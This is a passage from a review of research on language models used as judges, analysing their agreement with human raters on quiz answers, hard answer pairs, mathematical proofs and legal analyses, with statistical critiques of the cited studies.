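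In other results, agreement varied widely between properties, and even within one property. When GPT-4o judged which of two outputs followed an instruction, its κ was 0.84 on ordinary examples and 0.58 on examples designed to fool a judge. Its rank correlation with people was 0.82 on the quality of reasoning about school-level math problems and 0.57 on reasoning about everyday situations. All models did poorly at rating how engaging a reply is. The models also correlated better with non-experts than with experts, and agreed with people more about human-written text than about machine-written text. But these comparisons mix different datasets, so other differences in the material could be the cause.

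JUDGE-BENCH can't settle the relative comparison. Its "upper bound" for each dataset is the correlation between one person's ratings and the combined ratings of everyone, including that person. If three raters' scores were unrelated, this correlation would still be √(1/3), or about 0.58. The reported bounds for the four scale-rated datasets with the lowest α (0.33 or less) are between 0.56 and 0.62, so they give almost no information about what the raters have in common.

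Correcting for noise with α doesn't work either, because it would give GPT-4o an impossible score, above 1, on news summaries and on Chinese–English translation. This is probably because α, unlike a rank correlation, falls when one person scores more harshly than another. The correction is safer for the political science tasks, which have only two labels, if the coders say "yes" about equally often.

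### Why the relative comparison points both ways

In the political science tasks, the judges' agreement with people, as a share of people's agreement with each other, was higher where people agreed less, whereas in the Indian-language study it was lower where people agreed less. The age of the models is unlikely to explain this difference, because Nakamura and colleagues included several small models from 2024, and most of them still came close to the human level.

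Language probably accounts for some of the difference, since most language models see much more English than Kannada or Odia in training. A weak command of the language should matter most for linguistic acceptability, which depends on recognizing whether a phrase sounds natural, and least for task quality, where understanding the gist may be enough. That fits the low score for linguistic acceptability but explains the score for hallucinations less convincingly. The variation in the shortfall between languages is also hard to explain. Judges agreed with each other more than with people by 0.227 in Bengali but only 0.005 in Telugu, with fewer than 170 answers in each language.

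The studies also differ in how their tasks vary. All 14 coding tasks require the judge to read a passage and decide whether it fits a definition. A model that can do this for gun control can probably do it for commercial diplomacy, so the tasks differ mainly in how clearly the texts and the definition determine the answer. The three rubrics, however, call for different abilities, and a judge may have one and lack another.

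Why people disagree seems to matter most. The three political science coders had similar training and followed the same short codebook as the models. When the coders disagreed, it was often because the text or the rule was ambiguous, and the ambiguity affected the models in the same way. Under those conditions, a model behaves much like a fourth coder. Its agreement with people falls as people agree less with each other, and its relative score stays near 100% or rises above it.

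On linguistic acceptability, by contrast, the judges agreed with each other as much as people did (0.356 and 0.357), but agreement between judges and people was only 0.207. If both groups had responded to the same qualities with similar amounts of noise, the third figure would have been about as high as the first two. Dividing it by √(0.356 × 0.357) corrects for the noise in both groups and gives a correlation of about 0.58 between what the judges share and what the people share. The same calculation gives 0.67 for hallucinations and 0.83 for task quality. So on linguistic acceptability and hallucinations, people shared some basis for their ratings that the judges lacked, perhaps a sense of what sounds right in the language or knowledge of local conditions.

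How much people agree on a task is therefore a poor guide to how well a judge will do it. People agreed about as little on linguistic acceptability as on several of the coding tasks, such as deciding whether a diplomat's recollections concern commercial issues (α = 0.37). The recent models matched or exceeded the average human level on the low-agreement coding tasks, but on linguistic acceptability the judges reached little more than half the human level.

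## How accurate are judges when one answer is correct?

When every item has a known correct judgment, researchers can count a judge's errors directly, and noisy human ratings don't limit its score. In easier tests, the judge has the correct answer and only has to decide whether another answer matches it, while in harder tests it has to work out which of two answers is right.

### Matching an answer to a known one

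*Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) tested LLM judges on a task where people hardly disagree, so that the judges' failures couldn't be blamed on subjectivity. Nine language models answered 400 questions from TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions with short reference answers. Eleven models, given the reference answers, then marked each answer "correct" or "incorrect".

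Three people graded a sample of 1,200 answers. On average, each of them matched the majority's verdict 98.5% of the time. The equivalent Scott's π, which corrects for chance agreement and is similar to Cohen's κ, is 0.96. But each person's own vote counted towards the majority, so these figures overstate how often the graders agreed with each other. If each grader was outvoted on an average of 1.5% of answers, the three must have split on about 4.4% of them, so any two graders agreed on about 97%, a π of about 0.92.

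| Judge | Agreement with people (π) | Score it gave Llama-2 13B chat | Score it gave GPT-4 Turbo | Correlation of its ranking with people's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 56.5 | 91.5 | – |
| Llama-3 70B | 0.88 | 64.0 | 92.8 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.87 | 59.0 | 90.0 | 0.98 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.66 | 74.8 | 96.3 | 0.98 |
| Llama-3 8B | 0.59 | 82.8 | 97.3 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 2B | 0.26 | 41.0 | 80.5 | 0.71 |

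Thakur and colleagues conclude that even the best judges, Llama-3 70B and Llama-3.1 70B, score well below people, at 0.88 against 0.96. However, they scored the judges against one person's labels, so it is fairer to compare the judges with 0.92, which cuts the gap by about half.

The judges' scores are more worrying than their rates of agreement with people. Llama-3 8B matched people on well over 80% of answers, yet it scored all nine models too high, by 13 points on average and 26 for Llama-2 13B chat. Its errors didn't cancel out, because it wrongly accepted far more answers than it wrongly rejected.

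The inflation also depends on which model is being graded. The scores in the table imply that Llama-3 8B accepted at least 60% of the wrong answers from Llama-2 13B chat and at least two-thirds of those from GPT-4 Turbo. Llama-2 13B chat gave many more wrong answers, so its score rose by 26 points, while GPT-4 Turbo's rose by only 6. This narrowed the gap between the two models from 35 points to 14.5.

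The judges mostly ranked the nine models in the right order. Mistral 7B did so about as well as GPT-4 Turbo, despite a much lower π. A crude rule that accepts any answer whose text contains a reference answer did about as well too.

Thakur and colleagues report that even the strongest judges' scores differed from human scores by up to five points. In their full results, however, Llama-3 70B and Llama-3.1 70B overrated Llama-2 13B chat by 7.5 and 8.25 points.

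The judges had the most trouble with answers that were nearly right. GPT-4 Turbo caught 98% of answers that named the wrong person or thing, but only 34% of those that were too vague. For Llama-3 70B, the figures were 97% and 23%. A list of the Tudor monarchs that gives "Edward, Mary, and Elizabeth" without their numbers, for example, is too vague and counts as incorrect. The human graders had a written rule about such answers, but the judges' standard prompt left it out. Adding the rule and examples of it helped the best judges only slightly, so its absence probably isn't the main reason they missed vague answers.

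Some weaker judges made mistakes that an attentive person wouldn't, such as accepting "Yes" or "Sure" as the answer to a quiz question, or rejecting an answer that matched a reference answer word for word.

### Pairs with one right and one wrong answer

Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *JudgeBench*, removed the reference answer and chose much harder questions. (Their benchmark has nothing to do with JUDGE-BENCH, the collection of 20 datasets with human ratings.) They argue that crowd workers are a poor standard for such questions, because a worker who can't follow a proof or a program may prefer whichever answer is longer or sounds more plausible. They therefore took the labels from questions with known answers:

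1. Collect difficult questions that come with a correct answer and an automatic way to check responses.
2. Have GPT-4o answer each question several times.
3. Check the responses, and discard those on which a second model, GPT-4o-mini, disagrees with the automatic checker. These were mostly correct answers in an unexpected format.
4. Keep the questions that GPT-4o got right at least once and wrong at least once, and pair a right response with a wrong one.

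This produced 350 pairs: 154 on college-level knowledge in subjects such as law and physics, 98 on reasoning puzzles, 56 on mathematics and 42 on programming. One model wrote both responses in each pair, so they are similar in style and a judge can't easily choose between them by style alone.

The judge compares each pair of responses twice, with the order swapped the second time. It earns credit if it picks the right response both times, or if it picks the right one once and declares a tie the other time. If it picks a different response each time, the pair counts as wrong.

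With a plain prompt, GPT-4o got 50.9% of the pairs right. Asking it to write its own answer first raised this to 56.6%. Tan and colleagues' description of such results as just slightly better than random guessing is too harsh, because they count a pair as right only if the judge picks the correct response in both orders. A judge that guessed afresh each time would score only 25%, and one that always chose the first response would score zero. The 50% baseline applies only to a judge whose guesses don't depend on the order.

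GPT-4o was also at a particular disadvantage because every pair contained a mistake it had made itself. To measure this effect, the researchers built another 270 pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's responses. Claude's accuracy fell from 64.3% on GPT-4o's pairs to 44.8% on its own, while GPT-4o scored 53.9% on Claude's pairs. Both sets are therefore unusually hard, and a judge would make fewer errors on a typical sample of answers.

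Later versions of the benchmark's results include reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. These did far better.

| Judge | Knowledge | Reasoning | Mathematics | Coding | All 350 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.7% | 54.1% | 75.0% | 59.5% | 56.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.3% | 66.3% | 66.1% | 64.3% | 64.3% |
| o1-preview | 66.2% | 79.6% | 85.7% | 85.7% | 75.4% |
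| o3-mini, high effort | 67.5% | 89.8% | 87.5% | 100% | 80.9% |

o3-mini scored more than 20 points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet in each of reasoning, mathematics and coding, but only 5 points higher in knowledge. With time to think, a judge can often work out the answer to a puzzle, but it can't recall a fact it never learned.

Judging a pair was about as hard as solving the problem. When four models answered the same questions without seeing any candidate responses, three scored within about two points of their accuracy as judges. The fourth, Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 40% as a solver and 47% as a judge. Despite the similar overall scores, every model was better at judging than solving in mathematics and worse in coding, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 88% of the problems but identified the correct program in only 64% of the pairs.

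Choosing the correct answer in a JudgeBench pair doesn't depend on taste, and these judges seem to have been limited by their ability to solve the problem. This suggests that what makes a task hard for a model can differ from what divides people.

### Accuracy in 2026

Much smaller models can now reach an accuracy that only the best models could reach in early 2025. In *Structured Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Large Language Models with Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process*, He, Smirnov and colleagues (2026) had four open models score the responses in all 620 pairs from 1 to 10. The higher-scored response was correct 69.8% of the time for gpt-oss-20b, 75.8% for gpt-oss-120b, 82.7% for Qwen3.5-9B and 87.4% for Qwen3.5-35B.

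Cao and colleagues make the widest comparison, using 17 datasets that include JudgeBench. They report accuracy on a held-out quarter of each dataset. The table compares JudgeBench with IF-RewardBench, which tests whether a judge can tell how well answers follow instructions, and Arena-Expert, a set of human preferences from the chatbot comparison site LMArena.

| Judge | JudgeBench (154 pairs) | IF-RewardBench (202 pairs) | Arena-Expert (449 pairs) |
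|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 93.5% | 73.8% | 59.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 90.9% | 65.3% | 63.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 88.3% | 69.3% | 66.4% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 81.2% | 57.9% | 59.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 71.4% | 53.0% | 61.9% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 66.9% | 48.5% | 59.0% |
| Average of all 21 judges | 73.2% | 54.7% | 59.6% |

Kimi-K3 got 144 of the 154 JudgeBench pairs right, which is compatible with a true accuracy of about 88% to 96%. With so few pairs, small differences such as its four-pair lead over Qwen3.6-27B mean little, but its 34-pair lead over DeepSeek-V4-Pro is far too large to be luck. Model size doesn't explain that gap well, since DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.7 trillion parameters and Qwen3.5-4B, with 4 billion, beat it by 15 pairs.

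Cao and colleagues asked for each overall verdict with the answers in only one order, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. *CLM-as-a-Judge* (Nandakishore, 2026) gives an idea of how much this can matter. Qwen3-8B, which had to answer without reasoning first, was right on 61.1% of JudgeBench pairs. Across several benchmarks, it changed its verdict on 21.9% of items when the order changed. When its two verdicts differ, one of them is right, so if the same rate held on JudgeBench, its accuracy there would drop to about 50% under the stricter rule.

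The rule makes less difference for a very accurate judge. If Kimi-K3 were wrong on 6.5% of pairs in each order, it would be right in both orders on at least 87% of pairs, even if none of its errors fell on the same pair. This is above o3-mini's 80.9%, so the progress since early 2025 is probably real. By the same reasoning, DeepSeek-V4-Pro would be right in both orders on between 43% and 71% of pairs.

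*JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports results for OpenAI's newer GPT-6 on other benchmarks, including RM-Bench, which tests whether a judge notices subtle differences in content when the style of the answers varies. On its hard pairs, where the better answer has the plainer style, GPT-6 was 19.6 percentage points more accurate than Skywork, a model trained specifically to score answers. On the easy pairs, the two were about equally accurate. GPT-6 still made errors when it gave its verdict a probability of at least 90%, but plain style did little to mislead it, since it was wrong about 5% of the time on hard pairs and 4% on easy ones.

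### Correct labels don't guarantee high accuracy

For Kimi-K3, the results fit the expectation that judges do better on less subjective tasks. Its accuracy is highest on JudgeBench, lower on instruction following and lowest on human preferences. But 15 of the 21 judges scored lower on IF-RewardBench than on Arena-Expert, although following instructions is a more objective matter than preferring an answer. (Some of the lowest scores may be partly technical, because a verdict that the researchers couldn't read counted as an error.)

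Average accuracy also varied more among the datasets with benchmark labels than between the two kinds of dataset. It was 87.5% on RewardBench, 73.2% on JudgeBench and 54.7% on IF-RewardBench, and ranged from 58.1% to 73.7% on the datasets with preference labels. Cao and colleagues point out that the two kinds overlap, because RewardBench mixes several types of task and people's preferences can depend on correctness. Still, the difficulty of the pairs seems to affect accuracy at least as much as whether they have a right answer.

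### When better answers fool the judge more often

A judge's error rate can also change when the system it evaluates improves. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) studied coding agents, which use a language model to fix reported bugs in real software. Each project's tests show whether a fix works. Li compared the test results with the verdicts of three LLM judges on 35 versions of one agent, most of them built on different models.

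The judges ranked the versions fairly well, and their rankings had correlations of 0.71 to 0.79 with those from the tests. But the more capable the agent was, the more often the judges accepted fixes that failed the tests. This held when Li compared agents on the same bugs, so it wasn't just because better agents fail only on the hardest bugs. The pattern was at least as strong across eight versions of a second agent, where the average rank correlation between capability and false acceptance was 0.94. Perhaps a strong agent's failed fixes look more like working ones.

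Suppose an old and a new version each fix 60% of bugs, and a judge accepts 90% of the working fixes from both. If the judge also accepts 30% of the old version's failed fixes, it will pass the old version on 66% of bugs (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3). If it accepts 40% of the new version's failed fixes, it will pass the new version on 70%. The new version will then appear four percentage points better, although both fix the same share of bugs.

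Li examined 20 pairs of successive versions with three judges, for a total of 60 comparisons. In 32 of them, the judge's errors differed detectably between the two versions. In eight, the judge's verdicts alone would have established that the new version was better, when the tests could not. Correcting the new version's score with error rates measured on the old one raised the average error of a comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 points.

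Tests can miss faults, so passing them doesn't guarantee correctness, and Li treats them as a reference standard rather than the final truth. The definition of success mattered more in a second experiment with customer-service agents, where one judge reversed a nine-point difference between two agents because it penalized a habit that the official scoring ignored.

### Why 59% isn't an error rate of 41%

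An Arena-Expert label records which answer one person preferred, and someone else might have preferred the other. When Kimi-K3 disagrees with the label, it may have missed a mistake, or it may have chosen the answer that a reasonable minority, or even most people, would prefer.

How far this lowers the score depends on how much people agree about these pairs. If they agree on 66% of them, as in AlpacaFarm, even a judge that always sided with the majority would match only about 78% of the labels. A judge that scores 59% would be siding with the majority on about 66%, because

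0.66 × 0.78 + 0.34 × 0.22 ≈ 0.59

On this assumption, noise in the labels explains only part of Kimi-K3's low score. The judge would also disagree with the typical person more often than another person does, which could reflect different preferences as well as errors.

Noisy labels also make judges look more alike. The top 18 of the 21 judges on Arena-Expert scored between 55.7% and 66.4% there, but between 58.4% and 93.5% on JudgeBench. Kimi-K3 was the most accurate judge on JudgeBench but slightly below average on Arena-Expert, so a judge that is good at finding the right answer evidently doesn't always match people's preferences well.

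### Disagreement about what is correct

Cao and colleagues' judges had low agreement about correctness when they chose different winners. Much of the difference between this and their agreement on matters of taste comes from how the pairs were chosen, so it does not necessarily mean that judges are worse at facts.

| Which answer has more of this? | All pairs | Judges chose the same winner | Judges chose different winners |
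|---|---|---|---|
| Final-answer correctness | 88.1% | 91.9% | 66.0% |
| Factual accuracy | 83.0% | 86.9% | 64.2% |
| Humor | 92.3% | 92.2% | 92.2% |

Most judges weigh correctness heavily, so two judges who disagree about which answer is correct will often choose different winners. Disagreements about correctness are therefore unusually common among split verdicts. The figures in the table imply that judges who disagreed about final-answer correctness chose different winners about 42% of the time, compared with about 11% for judges who agreed about it. Humor rarely decides the winner, so judges agree about it as often in split verdicts as in verdicts overall.

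Selection can't explain everything. Judges agreed 89% of the time about which answer contained more hallucinations, whether or not they chose the same winner, even though hallucinations also strongly affect their choices. It is unclear why judges agree so much more about hallucinations than about factual accuracy.

Over all pairs, judges still agreed somewhat less about correctness than about humor. But these percentages include only consistent comparisons. Few pairs of answers differ clearly in humor, and those that do are probably easy to judge. Also, in some pairs both responses are right, so neither is more correct.

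When exactly one of two responses is correct, one judge must be wrong whenever two judges disagree. If they disagree on 12% of such pairs, their average error rate is at least 6%.

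## Can judges grade mathematical proofs?

A judge can grade a quiz answer by comparing it with a known answer. But many different arguments can prove the same theorem, so a judge grading a proof has to follow the reasoning. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2026) points out that mathematicians may disagree about which of two correct proofs is more elegant. Whether a proof is valid doesn't depend on taste, though, so proofs show how judges do on a task that is complex but not subjective.

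### What a grader has to do

A grader checks whether each step follows from the earlier ones, finds the first step that doesn't, and works out how much of the rest depends on it. Suppose a proof divides both sides of an equation by x − 1 without considering the case x = 1. The grader may deduct a point if that case takes one line to settle, but the proof fails if the case is the hard part of the problem. At olympiads, the leading school competitions, graders score each solution from 0 to 7 using a marking scheme that sets the points for each part.

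Experts mostly agree on whether a proof is valid. For *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov et al., 2025), 13 people with olympiad experience marked 5,062 proofs by language models as correct or incorrect. About a tenth of the proofs had two graders, who agreed on 90.4% of them. As 43% of the proofs in the corpus are correct, this corresponds to a κ of about 0.80, far above the experts' α of 0.40 for arguments. Most disagreements arose because one grader had overlooked an error, not because the graders had different standards. If graders make errors independently, 90.4% agreement implies that each is wrong about 5% of the time.

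### Valid or not

The best judge, GPT-5, did almost as well as a person on the same task. It matched the human verdict on 89.3% of 292 test proofs, and on 90.8% when it voted five times on each proof. The comparison with the human figure of 90.4% is fair because that figure also measures agreement with one fallible grader. If the human labels are right 95% of the time, 89.3% agreement implies that GPT-5 was right on about 94% of the proofs. Weaker models did much worse. GPT-4.1 matched 61.4% of the verdicts, fewer than the 64% it would have matched by rejecting every proof.

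Most of the models tested on their own proofs judged them less accurately than other models' proofs. OpenAI's o3, for instance, correctly judged 77% of its own proofs and 85–88% of proofs by three other models.

Later tests with newer models don't show much further progress. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) had six models grade competition proofs without seeing a correct solution for comparison. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of valid proofs a judge accepts and the share of flawed ones it rejects, ranged from 76.6% for the small Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The wording of the prompt mattered a great deal. A prompt that demanded strict step-by-step checking lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27 points, because the model began to reject valid proofs.

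Naik and colleagues also looked at how judges accept flawed proofs. Sometimes a judge repeats the faulty step in its own explanation and approves it. Other times it fills in a missing argument without noticing that the proof never gave one. The researchers made use of this second tendency with a prompt that asks the judge to repair the proof and to fail it if the repair is more than trivial. With 12 such prompts, the open model GPT-OSS-120B correctly identified the error in 137 of 140 flawed proofs at least once. The model could evidently find the errors, but no single prompt reliably made it do so, and some prompts rejected more than a third of the valid proofs.

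The problem remains even when judges have a correct solution to compare with. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) gave judges a correct solution along with each of 200 proofs from IMO-GradingBench, which Google DeepMind released in 2025. A proof passed if it earned at least 6 of 7 points.

| Judge | Agreement with human pass/fail | κ | Cost of 200 gradings |
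|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.5% | 0.72 | $0.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.5% | 0.68 | $32.45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, default setting | 84.0% | 0.66 | $7.07 |
| Failing every proof | 71.5% | 0 | – |

The margin of error is about five points, and GPT-OSS-120B averaged 85.1% over four runs, so the three models are effectively tied. If the human grades are as reliable as those in Dekoninck and colleagues' collection, a flawless judge would score about 95%. Grayzel also tried accepting a proof only if three cheap judges all passed it. On the full collection of 1,000 proofs, human graders had failed about one in seven of those accepted.

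### Partial credit

Deciding how many points a flawed proof deserves is harder than deciding whether it passes, and it leaves more room for opinion. *GTBench* (2026), a benchmark in graph theory, calls awarding partial credit for open-ended proofs inherently subjective and has three experts grade each one. A detailed marking scheme leaves graders less room for opinion.

Researchers often measure agreement on such grades with quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), a version of κ that penalizes each disagreement by the square of its size. A difference of one point counts as 1 and a difference of three points as 9. The formula is

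QWK = 1 − (mean squared difference between the two graders) / (mean squared difference expected by chance)

where the chance figure comes from pairing one grader's grades at random with the other's.

Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, used this measure on 48 solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). To make each one, they took a correct solution, picked a target grade at random, and planted errors that would lower the solution to that grade under the marking scheme. Of the 71 planted errors, 27 are logical gaps and 18 are misapplied theorems. Two experts graded the solutions independently.

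The table compares grades from some of the judges, averaged over 16 gradings of each solution, with the human grades. The judges had a correct solution and the marking scheme in the first four columns of figures, and neither in the last.

| Grader | QWK | Within one point | Average error, points | Average bias, points | QWK without help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two experts with each other | 0.76 | 85% | 0.62 | about 0 | – |
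| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.69 | 69% | 1.25 | −0.67 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.68 | 73% | 1.23 | +0.44 | 0.43 |
| GPT-5 | 0.59 | 69% | 1.44 | +0.98 | 0.48 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.49 | 65% | 1.58 | +1.33 | 0.39 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.43 | 52% | 1.88 | +1.50 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 31% | 3.10 | +3.06 | 0.03 |

No judge in the main evaluation reached 0.70 with the marking scheme, and none exceeded 0.53 without it. Most gave too many points when they had the scheme. A few small models, such as GPT-5 mini, did better without it. Ospanov and colleagues think the scheme leads such models to award most of the points on each line.

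The gap between judges and experts may be wider than the difference between their QWKs, which are 0.69 for the judges and 0.76 for the experts. The judges' results imply that the human grades have a standard deviation of about 2.3 points. The two experts' grades differed by 1.09 points (the square root of the mean squared difference), so with that spread their QWK should be about 1 − 1.09² / (2 × 2.3²), or 0.89, which is also the reported correlation between them. The lower figure of 0.76 could be an average of QWKs calculated separately for each problem, where grades vary less. Either way, the experts' average error was half that of the best judges.

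These results come from a small, deliberately difficult test. The planted errors are in otherwise correct solutions, where they are probably harder to notice than the errors a model makes when a problem is too hard for it. With 48 solutions, small differences between judges mean little. The 20 models in the study, the newest of which include Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, are also older than the leading models of late 2026.

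Still, the change from rating arguments to grading proofs, a less subjective task, has helped judges less than experts. Experts agree far more about these proofs than about arguments. Recent judges come close to the human level on arguments, and QWK and α are similar enough for a rough comparison. With the marking scheme, the best judge here reached 91% of the experts' level of agreement with each other, and without it 70%. If the experts' true figure is 0.89, those percentages fall to 78% and 60%.

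Some of the shortfall comes from how a judge chooses a grade. Ospanov and colleagues had a model write a defense of each of the eight possible grades, then repeatedly rate how fair the defenses were, rating the promising ones more often. Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 0.63 with this method, up from 0.45 by majority vote, and Qwen3.5-27B rose from 0.30 to 0.57. DeepSeek-V4-Flash improved only from 0.64 to 0.66.

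### University mathematics

Judges also miss errors in more advanced proofs. In *QEDBENCH*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) collected 272 problems from ten university subjects and had five models attempt them. Forty-eight human graders with doctoral-level training scored the proofs from 0 to 1, with 0.9 or more counting as a pass. Seven LLM judges then graded the same proofs.

| Judge | Proofs it passed | Flawed proofs it passed | Valid proofs it failed | Agreement with experts |
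|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 67.7% | – | – | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 12.3% | 79% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | 9% | 82% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | 2% | 74% |

(The agreement rates and the two whole-number figures for failed valid proofs follow from the paper's other numbers.)

DeepSeek-V3's pass rate was the closest to the experts', but only because the proofs it wrongly passed were partly offset by those it wrongly failed. GPT-5.2 Pro agreed with the experts more often, but still passed more than a third of the proofs they had failed. A judge that passed everything would have agreed with the experts on 68% of proofs.

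The direction of the bias depends on the subject. In combinatorics, which often requires constructing a new object, Llama 4 Maverick scored proofs 0.36 too high on average and Qwen 2.5 Max 0.30 too high. In complex analysis, where many proofs follow a standard recipe, Grok 4 scored them 0.15 too low and DeepSeek-V3 0.14 too low. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that experts accept proofs that skip routine steps there, while the models mark proofs down for omitting them. That kind of disagreement is about how much detail a proof needs, which is partly a convention.

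The judges also graded every proof under two rubrics. The "expert" rubric allows steps that a specialist would find trivial, while the "course-specific" one penalizes advanced theorems used without derivation. Switching rubrics made little difference to GPT-5.2 Pro's scores, which correlated with the experts' at 0.69 under the expert rubric and 0.67 under the course-specific one. The researchers infer that a model's internal standard of rigor largely overrides its instructions. This is plausible, but the human graders used only the expert rubric, so the study has no human scores to show how much the stricter rubric should have changed the grades.

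### Why averages look so much better

Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, report far higher figures. Their team at Google DeepMind built ProofAutoGrader, which gives Gemini 2.5 Pro a problem, a proof, a correct solution and grading guidelines. They ran it on 14 models' attempts at 30 basic and 30 advanced problems. The models' average grades from ProofAutoGrader and from human graders correlated at 0.96 on the basic problems and 0.93 on the advanced ones.

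These correlations are between averages, and averaging largely cancels out errors on single proofs. If a person gives four proofs 7, 1, 0 and 6 points, and a judge gives them 5, 3, 1 and 5, the judge is off by an average of 1.5 points per proof, yet both sets of grades average 3.5.

The same effect is strong enough to produce correlations like ProofAutoGrader's. If a judge's errors on single proofs are independent, with a standard deviation of 2 points, the error in an average over 30 proofs has a standard deviation of 2/√30, or about 0.37 points. The 14 models' average human grades on the advanced problems run from 0.2 to 4.6 points, with a standard deviation of about 1.16. The correlation between the judge's averages and the human averages would then be

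1.16 / √(1.16² + 0.37²) ≈ 0.95

A judge that is typically off by 2 points on a 7-point scale could therefore do about as well as ProofAutoGrader on this measure. The correlation would be lower if the models were more alike. For example, it would be 0.87 if the standard deviation between models were 0.65 points. Luong and colleagues found the same correlation for 170 of their internal systems, which may have resembled one another more than the public models did.

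Luong and colleagues compared the human and automatic grades of all 840 proofs. The most common disagreement was between "incorrect", worth 0 points, and "partial", worth 1, which barely changes an average. ProofAutoGrader also missed some high-level logical errors and sometimes graded unusual but correct solutions too harshly, so the researchers recommend that people verify individual grades.

They also had judges sort each of the 1,000 proofs in IMO-GradingBench into one of four categories of roughly equal size, without giving them a correct solution or guidelines. The best judge, o3, put 54.0% in the right category, compared with 25% for random guessing. By contrast, the team's grader for short final answers agreed with people on 98.9% of 800 answers.

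Consistent leniency narrows the gaps between systems, as with the quiz answers, and averaging doesn't remove the effect. GPT-5.2 Pro's error rates on the university proofs, for example, would shrink a 50-point gap to about 27 points. A correlation doesn't measure this narrowing, because it stays at 1 if all the gaps shrink in proportion.

### Research-level proofs

In research, the accuracy of a single verdict often matters more than average accuracy, because people may build on a result once they believe it. Two recent benchmarks in theoretical computer science use LLM judges to grade research-level proofs. The judge in *TCS-BENCH* (2026) sees both the true proof and the candidate, and accepts the candidate if at least three of four calls to Gemini 3.1 Flash approve it. *TCSAlgBench* (2026) reports that this judge agreed with experts on over 90% of 100 proofs after the developers refined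 its prompt.

*TCSAlgBench* uses a harder setup, in which three separate runs of GPT-5.5 see only the statement and the proof. One of the benchmark's authors checked ten accepted proofs and found them all correct. This is encouraging, but if only 80% of accepted proofs were correct, a sample of ten would still be all correct about 11% of the time. The check also can't show how many valid proofs the judge rejected.

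### Proofs that a computer can check

People can avoid much of this uncertainty by writing the proof for a proof assistant, a program that checks every step against fixed logical rules. The best known is Lean. Here is a very short proof in Lean that the order of addition doesn't matter:

`theorem add_swap (a b : ℕ) : a + b = b + a := Nat.add_comm a b`

The part before `:=` states the theorem, and the part after it is the proof, which here cites a fact from Lean's library. Lean accepts the line only if the proof establishes the theorem. It checks every step in the same way, even in a proof of a hundred thousand lines, and confident prose can't affect the result, so nobody needs to estimate how often Lean agrees with experts.

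However, Lean can't check whether the formal statement expresses what its author meant. For example, Lean's natural numbers don't include negatives, so it defines 2 − 3 as 0 for them. One can therefore prove in Lean that n − (n + 1) = 0 for every natural number n, although ordinary subtraction gives −1. A theorem with contradictory assumptions is also provable, whatever its conclusion. Someone still has to read the formal statement and the definitions it uses, and confirm that the proof adds no assumptions.

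Formalization thus makes the validity of a proof checkable, but a reader must still check that the formal statement means what it is supposed to mean. That is usually much less work, because a theorem that takes a few lines to state may take hundreds of pages to prove. An LLM judge could help, but this is again a judgment with a right answer and no procedure to establish it.

Formal proofs also can't replace graders everywhere. Gonzalez and colleagues point to the effort of translating mathematics into formal language, and Naik and colleagues say that automatic translation still handles the ambiguity of ordinary proofs poorly. Grayzel expects people and LLMs to keep grading most proofs in natural language until formal tools cover the breadth of research mathematics. In a classroom or competition, Lean also can't assign partial credit, because it rejects a proof with one missing case just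 as it rejects nonsense.

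## How do judges compare with experts in medicine, law, science and software?

Experts who grade open-ended professional work have to make judgment calls, such as how thorough a legal analysis is or whether dietary advice suits a client, even though this work seems more objective than debating because a diagnosis can be wrong and a program can fail to run. Agreement between experts ranges from barely above chance to almost perfect. LLM judges usually match experts best on narrow questions with explicit criteria, although they do poorly on some narrow questions too.

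### Legal reasoning

Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, had GPT-5.4 predict how the European Court of Human Rights would rule in recent freedom of expression cases. In these cases the Court asks four questions in turn: whether the authorities interfered with someone's expression, whether the law provided for the interference, whether it had a legitimate aim, and whether it was necessary in a democratic society. Three senior law students compared 60 of the model's analyses, covering 22 cases, with the Court's own reasoning. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro also graded analyses, using the same instructions as the students.

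| | Does the analysis include the step? | How comprehensive is the step? (1–5) | How concise is the analysis? (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students with each other, raw agreement | 97% | 87% within one point | 91% within one point |
| Students with each other, corrected for chance | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Judges with each other (α) | – | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| Judge with the students' consensus | 96–98% | correlation of 0.16–0.33 | correlation of 0.23–0.28 |

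The easiest of these questions to check is whether an analysis includes a step. Agreement on it was high, but that means little because GPT-5.4 almost never left a step out. The published figures imply that the students answered "no" in only 13 of 720 ratings, and that no step got a "no" from all three. A judge that always answered "yes" would have matched at least 98% of their labels.

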